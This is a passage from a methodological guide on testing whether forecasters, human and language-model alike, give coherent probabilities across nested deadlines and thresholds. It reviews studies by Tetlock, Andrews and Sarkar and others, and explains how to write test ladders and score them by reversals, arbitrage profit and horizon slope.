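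A single person's answers avoid this problem, but people do not repeat themselves exactly. In an experiment that Mellers and colleagues summarize, 27 general practitioners read 45 patient descriptions and estimated the probability of heart failure. Five patients appeared twice. The two estimates differed by more than ten percentage points in 38% of the cases, and by more than twenty in 13%. With variation of that size, a change from 15% to 24% would mean little in one doctor's estimates but much more in the average of a large group.

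We can learn almost nothing from the outcome about how sensitive forecasters were to the length of the period. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so the superforecasters' lower probabilities were better at both deadlines. But a forecaster who said 15% for both periods would have scored as well as the superforecasters at three months and better at six.

### Nuclear and border risks over 5, 10 and 25 years

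*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses nested forecasts over far longer periods, which Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Some were specialists in the topic and the rest were well-educated generalists. They estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes.

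Each person saw all three horizons together, and the instructions warned that the probability could not fall as the period grew, so these answers cannot show whether people would keep their probabilities in order without being told to. With this warning, the average probability rose by 4 percentage points from 5 to 10 years and by another 8 points from 10 to 25.

Tetlock and colleagues compared each person's later answers with those implied by their five-year answer under two rules. One rule compounds the risk, assuming a constant hazard rate. The other adds the same risk for every five years, so 20% for five years becomes 40% for ten and 100% for 25. If someone answered 20% for five years, 50% for ten and 80% for 25, compounding gives 36% and 67% for the two later periods, an average miss of 13.5 points. Across all the answers, compounding missed by an average of 8 points and adding by 10.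 People whose five-year answer was 10% or more mostly raised their later answers by less than compounding requires.

People may have answered this way because they started from the five-year figure and adjusted it too little. They may also have been judging a trait, such as how aggressive a government is or how badly it wants nuclear weapons. A trait has no time limit, so judging it doesn't help people decide how much to add for another fifteen years. Tetlock and colleagues also consider whether the risk was uneven over time and the forecasters were right not to compound it, but they doubt that this explanation fits the period.

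The answer scale makes these results harder to interpret. People could answer only in steps of 10%, from 0 to 100%, and were told to answer zero if the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Suppose a forecaster believes that a country has a 3% chance of going nuclear within five years, and correctly compounds this to 6% for ten years and 14% for 25. The forecaster has to answer 0%, 10% and 10%. The answers then seem to show an impossible rise from zero between five and ten years and no change between ten and 25, though the underlying beliefs are coherent.

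The accuracy results are more encouraging. By 2022 the 25-year questions had answers. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists in nuclear proliferation had given an average of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. On borders the specialists had no advantage. They gave an average of 37% to the changes that happened, compared with 41% for everyone else, and both groups gave 14% to those that didn't. Both groups still beat a base-rate forecaster who knew in advance how often borders would change.

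So people whose answers changed too little with the time horizon could still tell likely cases from unlikely ones. It is less clear whether the more accurate forecasters also compounded better. Tetlock and colleagues say they did, and the proliferation specialists' averages were the closest to compounding. But when the researchers tested whether specialists in general followed the formula more closely than others, they found no significant difference.

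Raising a probability too little for a longer period can even improve a score, because it partly offsets an initial estimate that was too high. Suppose someone gives a country a 50% chance of building a nuclear weapon within five years, which turns out to be far too high. Compounding gives 97% over 25 years, and if the country never builds one, the Brier score for that answer is 0.94. A forecaster who goes from 50% to only 60% scores 0.36.

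### A century of nuclear war risk

In 1997 the 34 forecasters also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. In the table below, the columns headed "constant rate" show each group's ten-year average compounded over the longer periods.

| Horizon | 11 proliferation specialists | Constant rate | 23 other forecasters | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
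| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

Over the whole ladder, the specialists have a horizon slope of 1.00 and the others 0.59. The two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years, so the difference in slope comes mainly from the specialists' lower starting point and does not show that only the specialists understood compounding. That starting point is also uncertain. The scale had no option between 0 and 10%, so the specialists' average of 5% probably means that about half of them chose each, and one or two different choices would have changed the slope noticeably.

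No one used a nuclear weapon in combat in the next 25 years, so the specialists scored better on the first two rungs. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this single outcome proves little. They calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

### When 50% means "don't know"

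In early 2011, US officials were trying to work out whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. As Tetlock tells the story, President Obama's advisers gave probabilities from about 35% to 95%, with 75% in the middle, and Obama replied that it sounded like a coin flip. Tetlock suspects that if friends had given Obama the same range of odds of a basketball team winning, he would have called the team a three-to-one favourite.

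Obama may have meant only that nobody knew. In surveys that ask for a probability, far more people answer 50% than 40% or 60%. In a 1999 paper, *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who answer 50% are using "fifty-fifty" as an everyday phrase for having no idea, without a particular number in mind. People gave this answer more often when they had to come up with a percentage themselves than when they could mark a place on a printed scale.

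A single answer of 50% can mean either that the person thinks the event is as likely as not or that they have no idea. A ladder of questions about the same event over different periods can help distinguish the two. Someone who thinks an event is as likely as not to happen within a year should give a higher figure for five years. Someone who has no idea about one year probably has no idea about five, and will say 50% again.

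Such answers also distort group averages. If 70% of a group gives an event a 10% chance within one year and a correctly compounded 19% within two, while the other 30% says 50% both times, the group averages are 22% and 28%, and the slope drops from 1 to 0.42. An analyst might conclude that the group adjusts too little, even though most of its members adjust correctly and the rest are not really giving probabilities.

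Rounding is a milder habit with a similar effect. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) counted the different probabilities that volunteers in the Good Judgment Project used over a year of forecasting. The average was 22 in the project's second year, close to the 21 available to someone who answers only in multiples of 5%. It rose to 30 in the following two years.

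The finer numbers did carry information, at least from the best forecasters. When the researchers rounded everyone's answers to seven equally wide categories, the Brier scores of untrained volunteers got worse by only 0.5%, but those of superforecasters got worse by 10.4%. The superforecasters' averages on the Assad questions, 15% and 24%, both fall in the second category, which runs from about 14% to 29%. Rounding would therefore make the superforecasters look as insensitive to the deadline as everyone else.

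### The chance of living to 75 or 85

Some of the largest collections of nested answers come from surveys of older people. The Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed Americans over 50 since 1992, asks them for the percent chance that they will live to at least 75 and, separately, to at least 85. Everyone who reaches 85 has also reached 75, so the second answer should not exceed the first, and equal answers imply no chance of dying between those ages.

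The economists Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry found that people's estimates of their own chances of survival carry information. The average estimates were fairly close to official life tables, and smokers and people in poor health gave lower figures. People also lowered their estimates after developing a serious illness. Respondents who were still alive at the next interviews had originally given chances about 50% higher than those who had died.

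When people estimate their chance of living to different ages, their answers vary too little with the target age. They underestimate their chance of reaching nearer ages and overestimate their chance of reaching distant ones, a pattern the economist Todd Elder calls *flatness bias*. Their answers can therefore help identify who is likely to live longer, yet poorly reflect how the chance of survival falls as the target age rises. Checking both requires separate tests, one comparing answers across people and one comparing them across ages.

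As with the 82-year-old monarch, the risk of death rises with age, so the horizon slope should be above 1. Suppose a life table gives a 60-year-old an 80% chance of living to 75 and a 50% chance of living to 85. The chance of dying is 20% within 15 years and 50% within 25, which gives a slope of 2.2. If the 60-year-old answers 65% and 45% for the chances of living to those ages, the slope is 1.2. That would look fine to a tester who expected a constant hazard rate, but it is much too low for human mortality.

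Round figures are very common here too, with many answers at 0%, 50% and 100%. The study's designers eventually added a follow-up question asking people who gave themselves a 50% chance of reaching 75 whether they considered the two outcomes about equally likely or were just unsure. Most chose "unsure", as Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin's account predicts.

The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed in 2010 to infer how each person rounds from their answers to the whole survey. Someone who answers 0%, 50% or 100% to dozens of questions probably means "somewhere in the middle" by 50%. If someone else uses figures such as 35% and 62% elsewhere, their 50% can be taken more literally. The same reasoning applies when a person gives identical answers to nested questions. If they usually round, the identical answers may hide a real difference, but they are better evidence of insensitivity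 if the person normally distinguishes 35% from 40%.

### Why naming the parts raises the probability

People sometimes give a narrower event a higher probability than a wider one that contains it. Tetlock illustrates this with floods. Half of a group estimates the chance that a flood somewhere in North America will kill at least 1,000 people in the next thirty years. The other half estimates the chance that an earthquake will make a dam collapse and cause such a flood. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but it makes a better story. When Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky ran an experiment of this kind in 1983, participants gave higher estimates for the flood caused by an earthquake.

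Tetlock regards this error, the Assad answers and the flat payments for birds as the same problem, since in each case people judge the picture in their mind rather than the size of the event. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler had developed a more formal account in 1994, which they called *support theory*. It starts from the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different numbers. Each description has a level of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

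s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Suppose "a deadly flood" has a support of 2 and "no deadly flood" has 8. The judged probability of a deadly flood is 2/10, or 20%. Rewording the first description as "a deadly flood caused by a hurricane, a dam failure or anything else" doesn't change the event, but it brings hurricanes and dam failures to mind, so the support might rise to 3. The judged probability would then be 3/11, or 27%.

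Tversky and Koehler call this *unpacking*, and the effect is larger when people judge each part separately. In one of their studies, students gave an average probability of 58% that a death in the United States was from natural causes. The averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

Support theory also suggests why changing the deadline has so little effect on people's answers. "Within ten years" doesn't mention any more causes or occasions than "within one year" does. If both phrases bring the same reasons to mind, they will have about the same support, and people will give about the same probability for each. Listing the ten years one by one would probably raise the answer, but for the wrong reason, since the period would be no longer.

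Unpacking can lower a probability as well as raise it. In experiments published in 2004, the psychologist Steven Sloman and colleagues found that this can happen when the examples are untypical. People thought a death from disease less likely when the question mentioned a few rare diseases "or any other disease" than when it just said "disease", apparently because the rare examples drew attention away from the common ones. Anyone comparing two rungs therefore has to keep the wording identical apart from the deadline or threshold. An extra example on one rung could move the answer in either direction, and the tester would mistake its effect for sensitivity to the deadline.

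## Writing the questions and asking them

No published study seems to have run a full nested-question test on a language model, with ladders for many subjects and a measure of how far the answers move, so a tester has to assemble the procedure from studies that cover parts of it. The example ladders below are invented.

### Choosing events and quantities

A deadline ladder needs an event that can happen at any time and cannot be undone. If researchers have developed a vaccine by March, they have also developed it by June. But a share price that is higher in March than today may fall back by June, so the questions about March and June are not nested, even though they differ only in the date.

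*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists the templates behind the questions in ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasters, including both of these kinds. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), ForecastBench asks some questions at up to eight horizons. Few of the templates are nested, so most of these sets are not ready-made ladders. One template is nested in reverse because it asks whether a swimmer will still hold a world record on a given date. Anyone who still holds it in June almost certainly held it in March, so the probability should fall as the date gets later.

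A small change of wording can often fix the problem. Murphy mentions a Polymarket question about what price Bitcoin will "hit" in May. If Bitcoin has hit $150,000 by the end of May, it will also have hit it by the end of June, whatever the price is then.

For a threshold ladder, the tester needs a quantity whose past values show how much it usually varies. Otherwise the tester can't tell which thresholds are in doubt. ForecastBench has two question templates about political violence. The first is whether a country will have more incidents in a 30-day period than its recent average, and the second is, roughly, whether it will have ten times as many. These questions are nested, but a tenfold increase is so rare that a good forecaster would nearly always give it a probability close to zero.

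### Spacing the rungs

Four to six rungs are usually enough, but two are not, because they can't show where the answers change. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measured how often 30 models chose a long-term option over a short-term one at different time horizons. Anthropic's Claude models chose it at most 3% of the time at every horizon under ten years, and 99% of the time at ten. The paper measured choices rather than probabilities, but if a forecaster's probabilities jumped in the same way, a tester would find little or no sensitivity by asking about one and five years, and a great deal by asking about five and ten.

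The nested questions should be far enough apart that a reasonable forecaster's answers would have to differ by more than the noise in the model's answers. Suppose a model's answers to the same question vary by about five percentage points from one session to the next, and the event has a 10% chance of happening each year. With deadlines of 12, 13, 14 and 15 months, the correct answers are 10.0%, 10.8%, 11.6% and 12.3%, and the noise would hide these differences. With deadlines of one, two, five and ten years, the smallest difference between successive answers is nine points.

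The same deadlines would not work for an event with a 0.1% chance per year, because the answers would range only from 0.1% to 1% and rounding could hide most of the change. Some systems also cut off extreme answers. Murphy's forecasting agent, for example, cannot submit a probability below 2% or above 98%, so it would give 2% at every deadline. A more likely event is a safer choice.

Thresholds should lie within about two standard deviations of the expected value, because answers hardly change further out, as the inflation example showed.

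### A deadline ladder and a threshold ladder

This is a template for a deadline ladder:

*Will at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.0 or higher, with its epicentre within 200 km of [city], occur from 1 January 2027 to [deadline], inclusive, in UTC, according to the US Geological Survey's online catalogue?*

The deadlines are 31 December of 2027, 2028, 2031 and 2036. The table gives the answers for a city with a constant 10% chance per year, next to a careless version of the ladder.

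| Horizon | Expected answer | Careless wording | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | Will a magnitude 6 earthquake strike near the city by 2028? | "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends |
| 2 years | 19% | Will a magnitude 6 earthquake strike near the city in 2028? | Leaves out 2027 |
| 5 years | 41% | Will a destructive earthquake strike near the city by the end of 2031? | Replaces the magnitude with a vaguer condition |
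| 10 years | 65% | With pressure building on the fault, will a magnitude 6 earthquake strike near the city by the end of 2036? | Adds a reason to expect an earthquake |

These mistakes can mislead the tester in either direction. The chance of an earthquake in 2028 alone is 10%, the same as in 2027, so a perfect forecaster would give the same answer for both years and seem to ignore the deadline. The remark about pressure on the fault could raise the last answer, as unpacking does, and make a forecaster that ignores the deadline seem to account for it.

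Real question sets contain similar faults. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. The title gives the deadline as "before 2030", but the detailed rules allow a landing up to 31 December 2030. In a ladder with yearly deadlines, the title and the rules would belong to different rungs.

This is a template for a threshold ladder:

*Will the highest air temperature that the national weather service records at [airport] in July 2027 be [threshold] or higher?*

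Suppose the highest July temperature at this airport has averaged 31°C in past years, with a standard deviation of 2°C. The expected answers come from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

| Threshold | Expected answer | Careless wording | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.0°C | 93% | Will July's highest temperature be between 28°C and 30°C? | Excludes hotter months, so the right answer is only 24% |
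| 30.0°C | 69% | Will July's average temperature be 30°C or higher? | Asks about a different quantity |
| 32.0°C | 31% | Will it reach 32°C anywhere in the city in July? | Other parts of the city may be hotter than the airport |
| 34.0°C | 7% | Will it reach 34°C this summer? | Adds June and August |

Thresholds should also be round numbers that the tester sets in advance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes a question, which another team generated from news articles, about whether a recall of apple juice will expand to 133,500 cases. Such an exact number suggests that someone has already counted the cases, so a model could guess the answer without forecasting.

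### Checking the ladder before asking

A program that fills in the template can also check that only the deadline or threshold differs between rungs. It should check the finished text, because rounding and formatting can change a number. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) used questions in which several amounts of money together implied a threshold probability. After rounding the amounts for readability, the researchers recalculated the threshold from the text of each finished question.

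When people or models write the rungs freely, someone has to check that each narrower event really implies the wider one. Paleka and colleagues used a language model for this check and gave it worked examples. In one valid pair, an epidemic defined as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people is also an epidemic under a definition of more than 10. In an invalid pair, the first event is that at least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the second is that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. Whether the first implies the second depends on the world's population in 2050. The instructions also tell the model to reject pairs in which the second question only makes a definition vaguer, as "destructive" does in the earthquake ladder.

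Each rung also has to be clear enough for anyone to settle. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) contains a useful checklist for this. The checklist covers whether the question defines its key terms, whether each date has a year and a time zone, whether a threshold means "at least" or "more than", whether the source that settles the question will be unambiguous, and whether a technicality could produce an unexpected answer. For the temperature ladder, the tester might need to decide in advance how to settle the questions if the airport's weather station breaks down in July.

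The tester should then fix the full list of questions before asking any of them. A tester who adds rungs after seeing the first answers may unintentionally add them where a model looks worst. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) fixed its questions in advance for 21 models that return probabilities for fixed-format questions about a text, such as whether a customer is asking for a refund. Every model received the same requests, which varied only the questions and not the text.

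### Many subjects, and controls that should change nothing

A single ladder can't reveal whether a model is using a fixed formula, as the example of the two monarchs showed, so the tester repeats the ladder for many cities, keeping the deadlines, magnitude and radius the same. Some of the cities should be in active earthquake zones and others in quiet ones. They should also be far apart, because one earthquake could settle the question for several neighbouring cities.

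The next step is to add controls, which are changes that should not affect the answer. The simplest is to paraphrase one rung. If rewording a question changes the answer by eight points, a nine-point difference between deadlines is weak evidence that the deadline mattered. Another control is to add an irrelevant remark.

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, used an unrelated warning as a control. They gave models a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its value elsewhere. Some prompts also warned that the points did not determine a unique curve, while others included the unrelated warning. When they asked for each value separately, the relevant warning substantially changed the spread of answers, and the unrelated one had little effect. The models were therefore responding to what the warning meant and not just to extra text.

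A model that searches the web can give different forecasts each time it is asked the same question. Murphy ran the same agent five times on whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The runs found different pages, and their forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around a mean of 57%. If the model searches separately for each rung, differences of this size could easily put a ladder out of order or make a flat one look steep. The tester can avoid this by turning search off or by giving the model the same documents for every rung. Those documents should not include market prices for the same ladder, because the model could copy them.

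### One question per session, or the whole ladder at once

The tester's main choice is whether to ask each rung in a fresh session or show the model the whole ladder. A fresh session keeps the other rungs and the model's earlier answers out of its context. Asking this way also matches how most people use a model, since someone who asks about an earthquake in the next ten years has rarely just asked about the next year. Paleka and colleagues also asked their linked questions separately.

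Showing all the rungs together tests whether the model can apply the rule once the comparison is in front of it, as when people see every version of the bird survey. If a model gives flat answers in separate sessions but sensible ones to the full ladder, it probably has the information that longer periods carry more risk but doesn't use it when answering a single question.

Both versions are worth running, in different sessions, with their results reported separately. In the joint version, the tester should shuffle the questions, since a list ordered from one year to ten encourages the model to write a rising series of numbers. Asking the questions one after another in a single conversation is a poor substitute for separate sessions, because the model can read its earlier answers.

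The tester also needs a rule for unusable replies. Andrews and Sarkar accepted a reply only if it had exactly the requested format and a number from 0 to 1, and otherwise asked again. They repeated about 1% of requests to their main model because of unusable replies or technical errors. If some rungs need many more repeats than others, the accepted answers on those rungs might not be typical.

### Fourteen questions about one day's return

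Andrews and Sarkar's study of stock returns has the most detailed evidence on how the way of asking affects coherence. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 "stock-days". For each, they showed the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without the company's name and asked about the next day's return.

The researchers measured returns in units of the stock's recent standard deviation and divided them into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. An event is any combination of these ranges except none, which is impossible, and all four, which is certain, so there are 14 events. The researchers asked the model each question in a separate session and requested a probability to four decimal places.

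The 14 events contain 36 nested pairs, including the three formed by "below −1", "below 0" and "below 1". The study scored all 14 answers together by their arbitrage profit instead of scoring monotonicity separately. This profit is also the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, so a profit of 0.01 means that no answer has to move by more than one percentage point.

Of the 15 models, GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, was the most coherent, with an average of 0.0021. On six of the 100 stock-days, its figure was at least 0.01. Rounding to four decimal places can produce at most 0.00005, which is too little to explain these errors. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.1994, almost a hundred times as high. A forecaster who answered 50% to all 14 questions would get 0.25.

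Accuracy varied much less, with the models' average Brier scores ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. When Andrews and Sarkar compared the models in pairs, they could tell the two models apart by coherence in 101 of 105 pairs, but by accuracy in only 32. More coherent models were still usually more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

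That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the next day's return is close to unpredictable. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about individual stocks and always gives the four ranges the bell curve's probabilities of about 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%. If returns fell in the ranges that often, this forecaster's expected Brier score would be about 0.205, near the middle of the models' scores. So a model could do well here just by knowing how stock returns are usually spread. Some of the correlation is also arithmetic, since any incoherent set of probabilities can be adjusted to a coherent one that has a better Brier score whatever the outcome.

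### What changed when the prompt changed

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the same 14 events.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Add how often the past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count them itself, then apply judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
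| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two events together, neither containing the other | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average the answers from five repeats | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant or personal note | Usually higher, in some cases about tenfold |

Asking all 14 questions together, in random order, reduced incoherence to about the level that rounding alone would produce. The model could evidently give coherent answers about these events, but didn't do so reliably when asked one question at a time. Pairing less closely related questions made the answers worse, so grouping alone doesn't explain the improvement.

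The irrelevant notes came from an imaginary person requesting the forecast. Incoherence rose when this person mentioned drinking coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. It rose most when they said they were "feeling really optimistic", or that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling the probability was around 70%. The same note accompanied all 14 questions, so if it pulled the answers for both an event and its opposite towards 70%, their sum would rise above 100%. A pull towards one number would flatten the answers on a ladder, so a stray figure in the prompt could make a model look less sensitive than it normally is.

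GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five repeats to 95% of the questions, so randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence, and there was little variation for averaging to smooth out. Stable answers on a ladder aren't necessarily good ones. A model can give 30% for every deadline each time it is asked, and asking more often won't reveal the problem.

The badly incoherent example quoted earlier suggests that some errors may come from miscounting. Its three probabilities match 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed 60 past returns. The model seems to have counted the returns in each range and made a mistake, since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. This would also explain why supplying the correct counts helped. The instruction to count the returns may have made things worse because it also asked for judgement, which the model could apply differently in each session.

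Further experiments added questions about combinations of events, such as two stocks both rising, which gave the model more ways to contradict itself, and it became less coherent. To check whether this was just because there were more questions, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions that were more or less closely linked, and found more incoherence in the closely linked sets. In another experiment, answers about the next day were more coherent when the introduction mentioned a three-day period than when it mentioned two days. A tester should therefore use the same introduction for every question in a nested set and mention the deadline only in the question itself.

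All these prompt experiments covered only stock returns and used one model, which the researchers had picked partly because it looked unusually coherent in early trials. A less coherent model might not improve as much when the prompt includes all the questions, and political or scientific events don't have 60 past values to count.

### What joint answers gain and lose

Answers given together can be more coherent without being more accurate. In Lei and Cooper's curve experiments, models produced more coherent curves when they gave all the values in one reply, because they could fit each new value to the ones they had already written. But across six models, those curves agreed less well with what the models had been told about the shape of the unknown curve. An early mistake can spread to later values in this way. Similarly, if a model starts a ladder with a bad estimate of 40% for one year,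 it may fit its other answers to that number and still produce a perfectly ordered set.

*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports a better result with dice. The researchers asked Google's model Gemma for the probabilities of an event and its opposite in one prompt, and let it reason first. The two probabilities almost always added up to 1, and they were closer to the true values than separate answers had been. Since the researchers introduced joint questions and reasoning together, we can't tell which of the two helped. Dice also have exact probabilities that a model can work out, while Lei and Cooper's models had to answer questions about an uncertain curve without reasoning first. Most forecasts, like the curve, lack such exact probabilities, so a tester should not assume that the joint ladder is more accurate.

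A model may answer several questions sent in one request as if each had been asked alone. Feng checked whether the answer to a question changed when other questions accompanied it. For 19 of the 21 models, it generally did not, so seeing the questions together did not help those models make their answers consistent. Before treating a batch as a joint test, a tester should check that the model can use the other rungs when it answers each one.

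## Scoring order, size of change and noise

After collecting the answers, the tester turns each ladder into a few numbers. The four invented forecasters below show what different scores detect. A country will hold a referendum on a new constitution in 18 months, and each forecaster gives the probability that the country adopts a new constitution within one, two, five and ten years.

| Forecaster | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
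|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Disordered | 35% | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| Formula | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| Event-specific | 2% | 25% | 32% | 35% |

The formula forecaster assumes a 10% chance per year for every event. The event-specific forecaster knows about the referendum, expects it to fail, and sees little chance of a second attempt.

### Scores for order

The simplest score is the share of reversed pairs. Four rungs form six pairs, and the disordered forecaster reverses three of them (one year against two, one against ten, and five against ten), so its share is 50%. The other forecasters reverse none. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses a similar score, the share of neighbouring rungs in the right order. Ties count as correct, as logic requires, so the flat forecaster gets a perfect score. Both scores ignore the size of a reversal, so a drop from 40% to 39% counts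 as much as one from 40% to 4%.

Another option is to correlate the order of the answers with the order of the deadlines. Fluri and colleagues did this for predicted quantities, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by each of five years. If there are n rungs and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a rung's position and the rank of its answer. The disordered forecaster's answers rank 3, 1, 4, 2, so the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2 in size, their squares add up to 10, and ρ is 0. The score is (1 − ρ)/2, which runs from 0 for perfect order to 1 for perfect reversal. The disordered forecaster gets 0.5, the average score for answers in random order.

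The flat forecaster has no score, because a correlation is undefined when one of the two lists never varies. A tester who averages over many ladders can easily miss this, and dropping the undefined cases removes the flat answers that the test should find.

Arbitrage profit depends on the size of the error. Suppose a forecaster gives probability a for the earlier deadline and a lower probability b for the later one. As with the jumbled forecaster earlier, a bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on the earlier deadline and buys one on the later deadline. The bettor trades half a ticket on each, for a total stake of one ticket, receiving a/2 and paying b/2. The payouts either cancel out or favour the bettor, so the bettor makes at least (a − b)/2, half the gap between the two probabilities.

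No other split of the stake guarantees a larger profit. As in Andrews and Sarkar's study, the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest adjustment that makes the answers coherent. Here, that adjustment moves both answers to their midpoint, changing each by half the gap between them.

For a whole ladder, the profit is half the largest reversal. The disordered forecaster's largest reversals are ten points, so the profit is 0.05. Moving each answer by five points, to 30%, 30%, 35% and 35%, would put them in order.

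This score depends only on the worst reversal. A forecaster who said 35%, 25%, 40% and 45% would also get 0.05, with one reversed pair instead of three. Adding rungs can raise the profit but never lower it, so comparisons are fair only between ladders with the same rungs. To make every reversal count, a tester can average the drops over all pairs, counting pairs in the right order as zero. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) does this for a similar check. The disordered forecaster's average drop is 25/6, or about 4.2 points.

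### Giving more weight to errors near 0 and 1

A drop from 50% to 45% and a drop from 6% to 1% yield the same arbitrage profit, though the second is arguably much worse. An insurer who used the 1% figure would charge a sixth as much as one who used the 6% figure.

Paleka and colleagues use a version of arbitrage that treats the two cases differently. They imagine a market maker who starts with the forecaster's probabilities as prices and changes them as people trade. A trader who moves a price from q to p earns log p − log q if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it does not. For a reversed pair, the trader's best strategy is to move both prices to the same value, which guarantees a profit of

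−2 log(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

Paleka and colleagues derive this formula for two wordings of one question. It also holds for a reversed nested pair, because the only additional outcome is that the event happens between the deadlines, and the trader earns more in that case.

| Earlier answer | Later answer | Half the gap | Logarithmic-market profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
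| 6% | 1% | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 6% | 0% | 0.030 | 0.062 |

The logarithm makes the score depend on ratios. A drop from 6% to 1% scores almost nine times as high as a drop from 50% to 45%, because 6% is six times 1%, while 50% is only 1.1 times 45%. Changes near 100% also score high, because the ratio between the chances of the event not happening is large.

The drawback, shown in the last row, is that a forecaster who believes 0.4% and rounds it to zero scores much worse than one who rounds it up to 1%. Testers should therefore check whether the worst scores come from rounded answers near 0% or 100%.

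The disordered forecaster's two ten-point reversals give a trader profits of 0.012 and 0.011. The trader can exploit both at once, for a total of 0.023 across the ladder. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01. Near 50%, a reversal must be about ten points to reach that threshold, but a four-point drop from 6% to 2% is enough.

### How far the answers move

The flat forecaster has no reversals and offers no arbitrage. To detect the problem, the tester needs the horizon slope. With more than two rungs, the tester fits a straight line to y = log(−log(1 − p)) against the logarithm of the horizon. For horizons of 1, 2, 5 and 10 years, least squares gives

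slope = 0.375 × (y₁₀ − y₁) + 0.149 × (y₅ − y₂).

The first and last rungs therefore have the most influence. On a threshold ladder, the tester can fit the probit line in the same way.

The slope also needs a confidence interval. The textbook formula is misleading here because it bases the interval's width on how far the points lie from the fitted line. Flat answers lie exactly on a line, so their interval has zero width however much they change the next day. The event-specific forecaster's interval would run from −1.3 to 3.6 even if its answers never changed, because the referendum makes them depart from a straight line.

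It is better to base the interval on repeated answers. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the slope, along with the other scores. The intervals assume that the tester averages five repeats and that each answer varies between repeats with a standard deviation of three percentage points, or one point for the event-specific forecaster's 2%.

| Score | Flat | Disordered | Formula | Event-specific |
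|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Rank-correlation score | Undefined | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrage profit | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic-market profit | 0 | 0.023 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizon slope | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Interval for the slope | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.07 | 0.89 to 1.11 | 1.02 to 1.36 |

The flat and disordered forecasters have almost the same slope, so only the order scores distinguish them. The formula and event-specific forecasters have overlapping intervals despite very different ladders. The event-specific forecaster's slope is 3.83 between one and two years, 0.32 between two and five, and 0.16 between five and ten. Because a single slope can obscure a jump like this, a tester should also report the separate slopes.

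When probabilities are small, the slope is sensitive to small changes in them. If the event-specific forecaster's first-year probability were 1% instead of 2%, its slope would rise from 1.19 to 1.45. If the probability were 3%, the slope would fall to 1.04.

### Separating contradictions from noise

The disordered forecaster might be a flat forecaster with unsteady answers. If a forecaster's answers vary at random around 30% at every deadline, about half of its pairs will be reversed. Repeating the questions shows which explanation is right. The forecaster really does contradict itself if it gives the same four numbers each time, but the reversals are noise if the order keeps changing.

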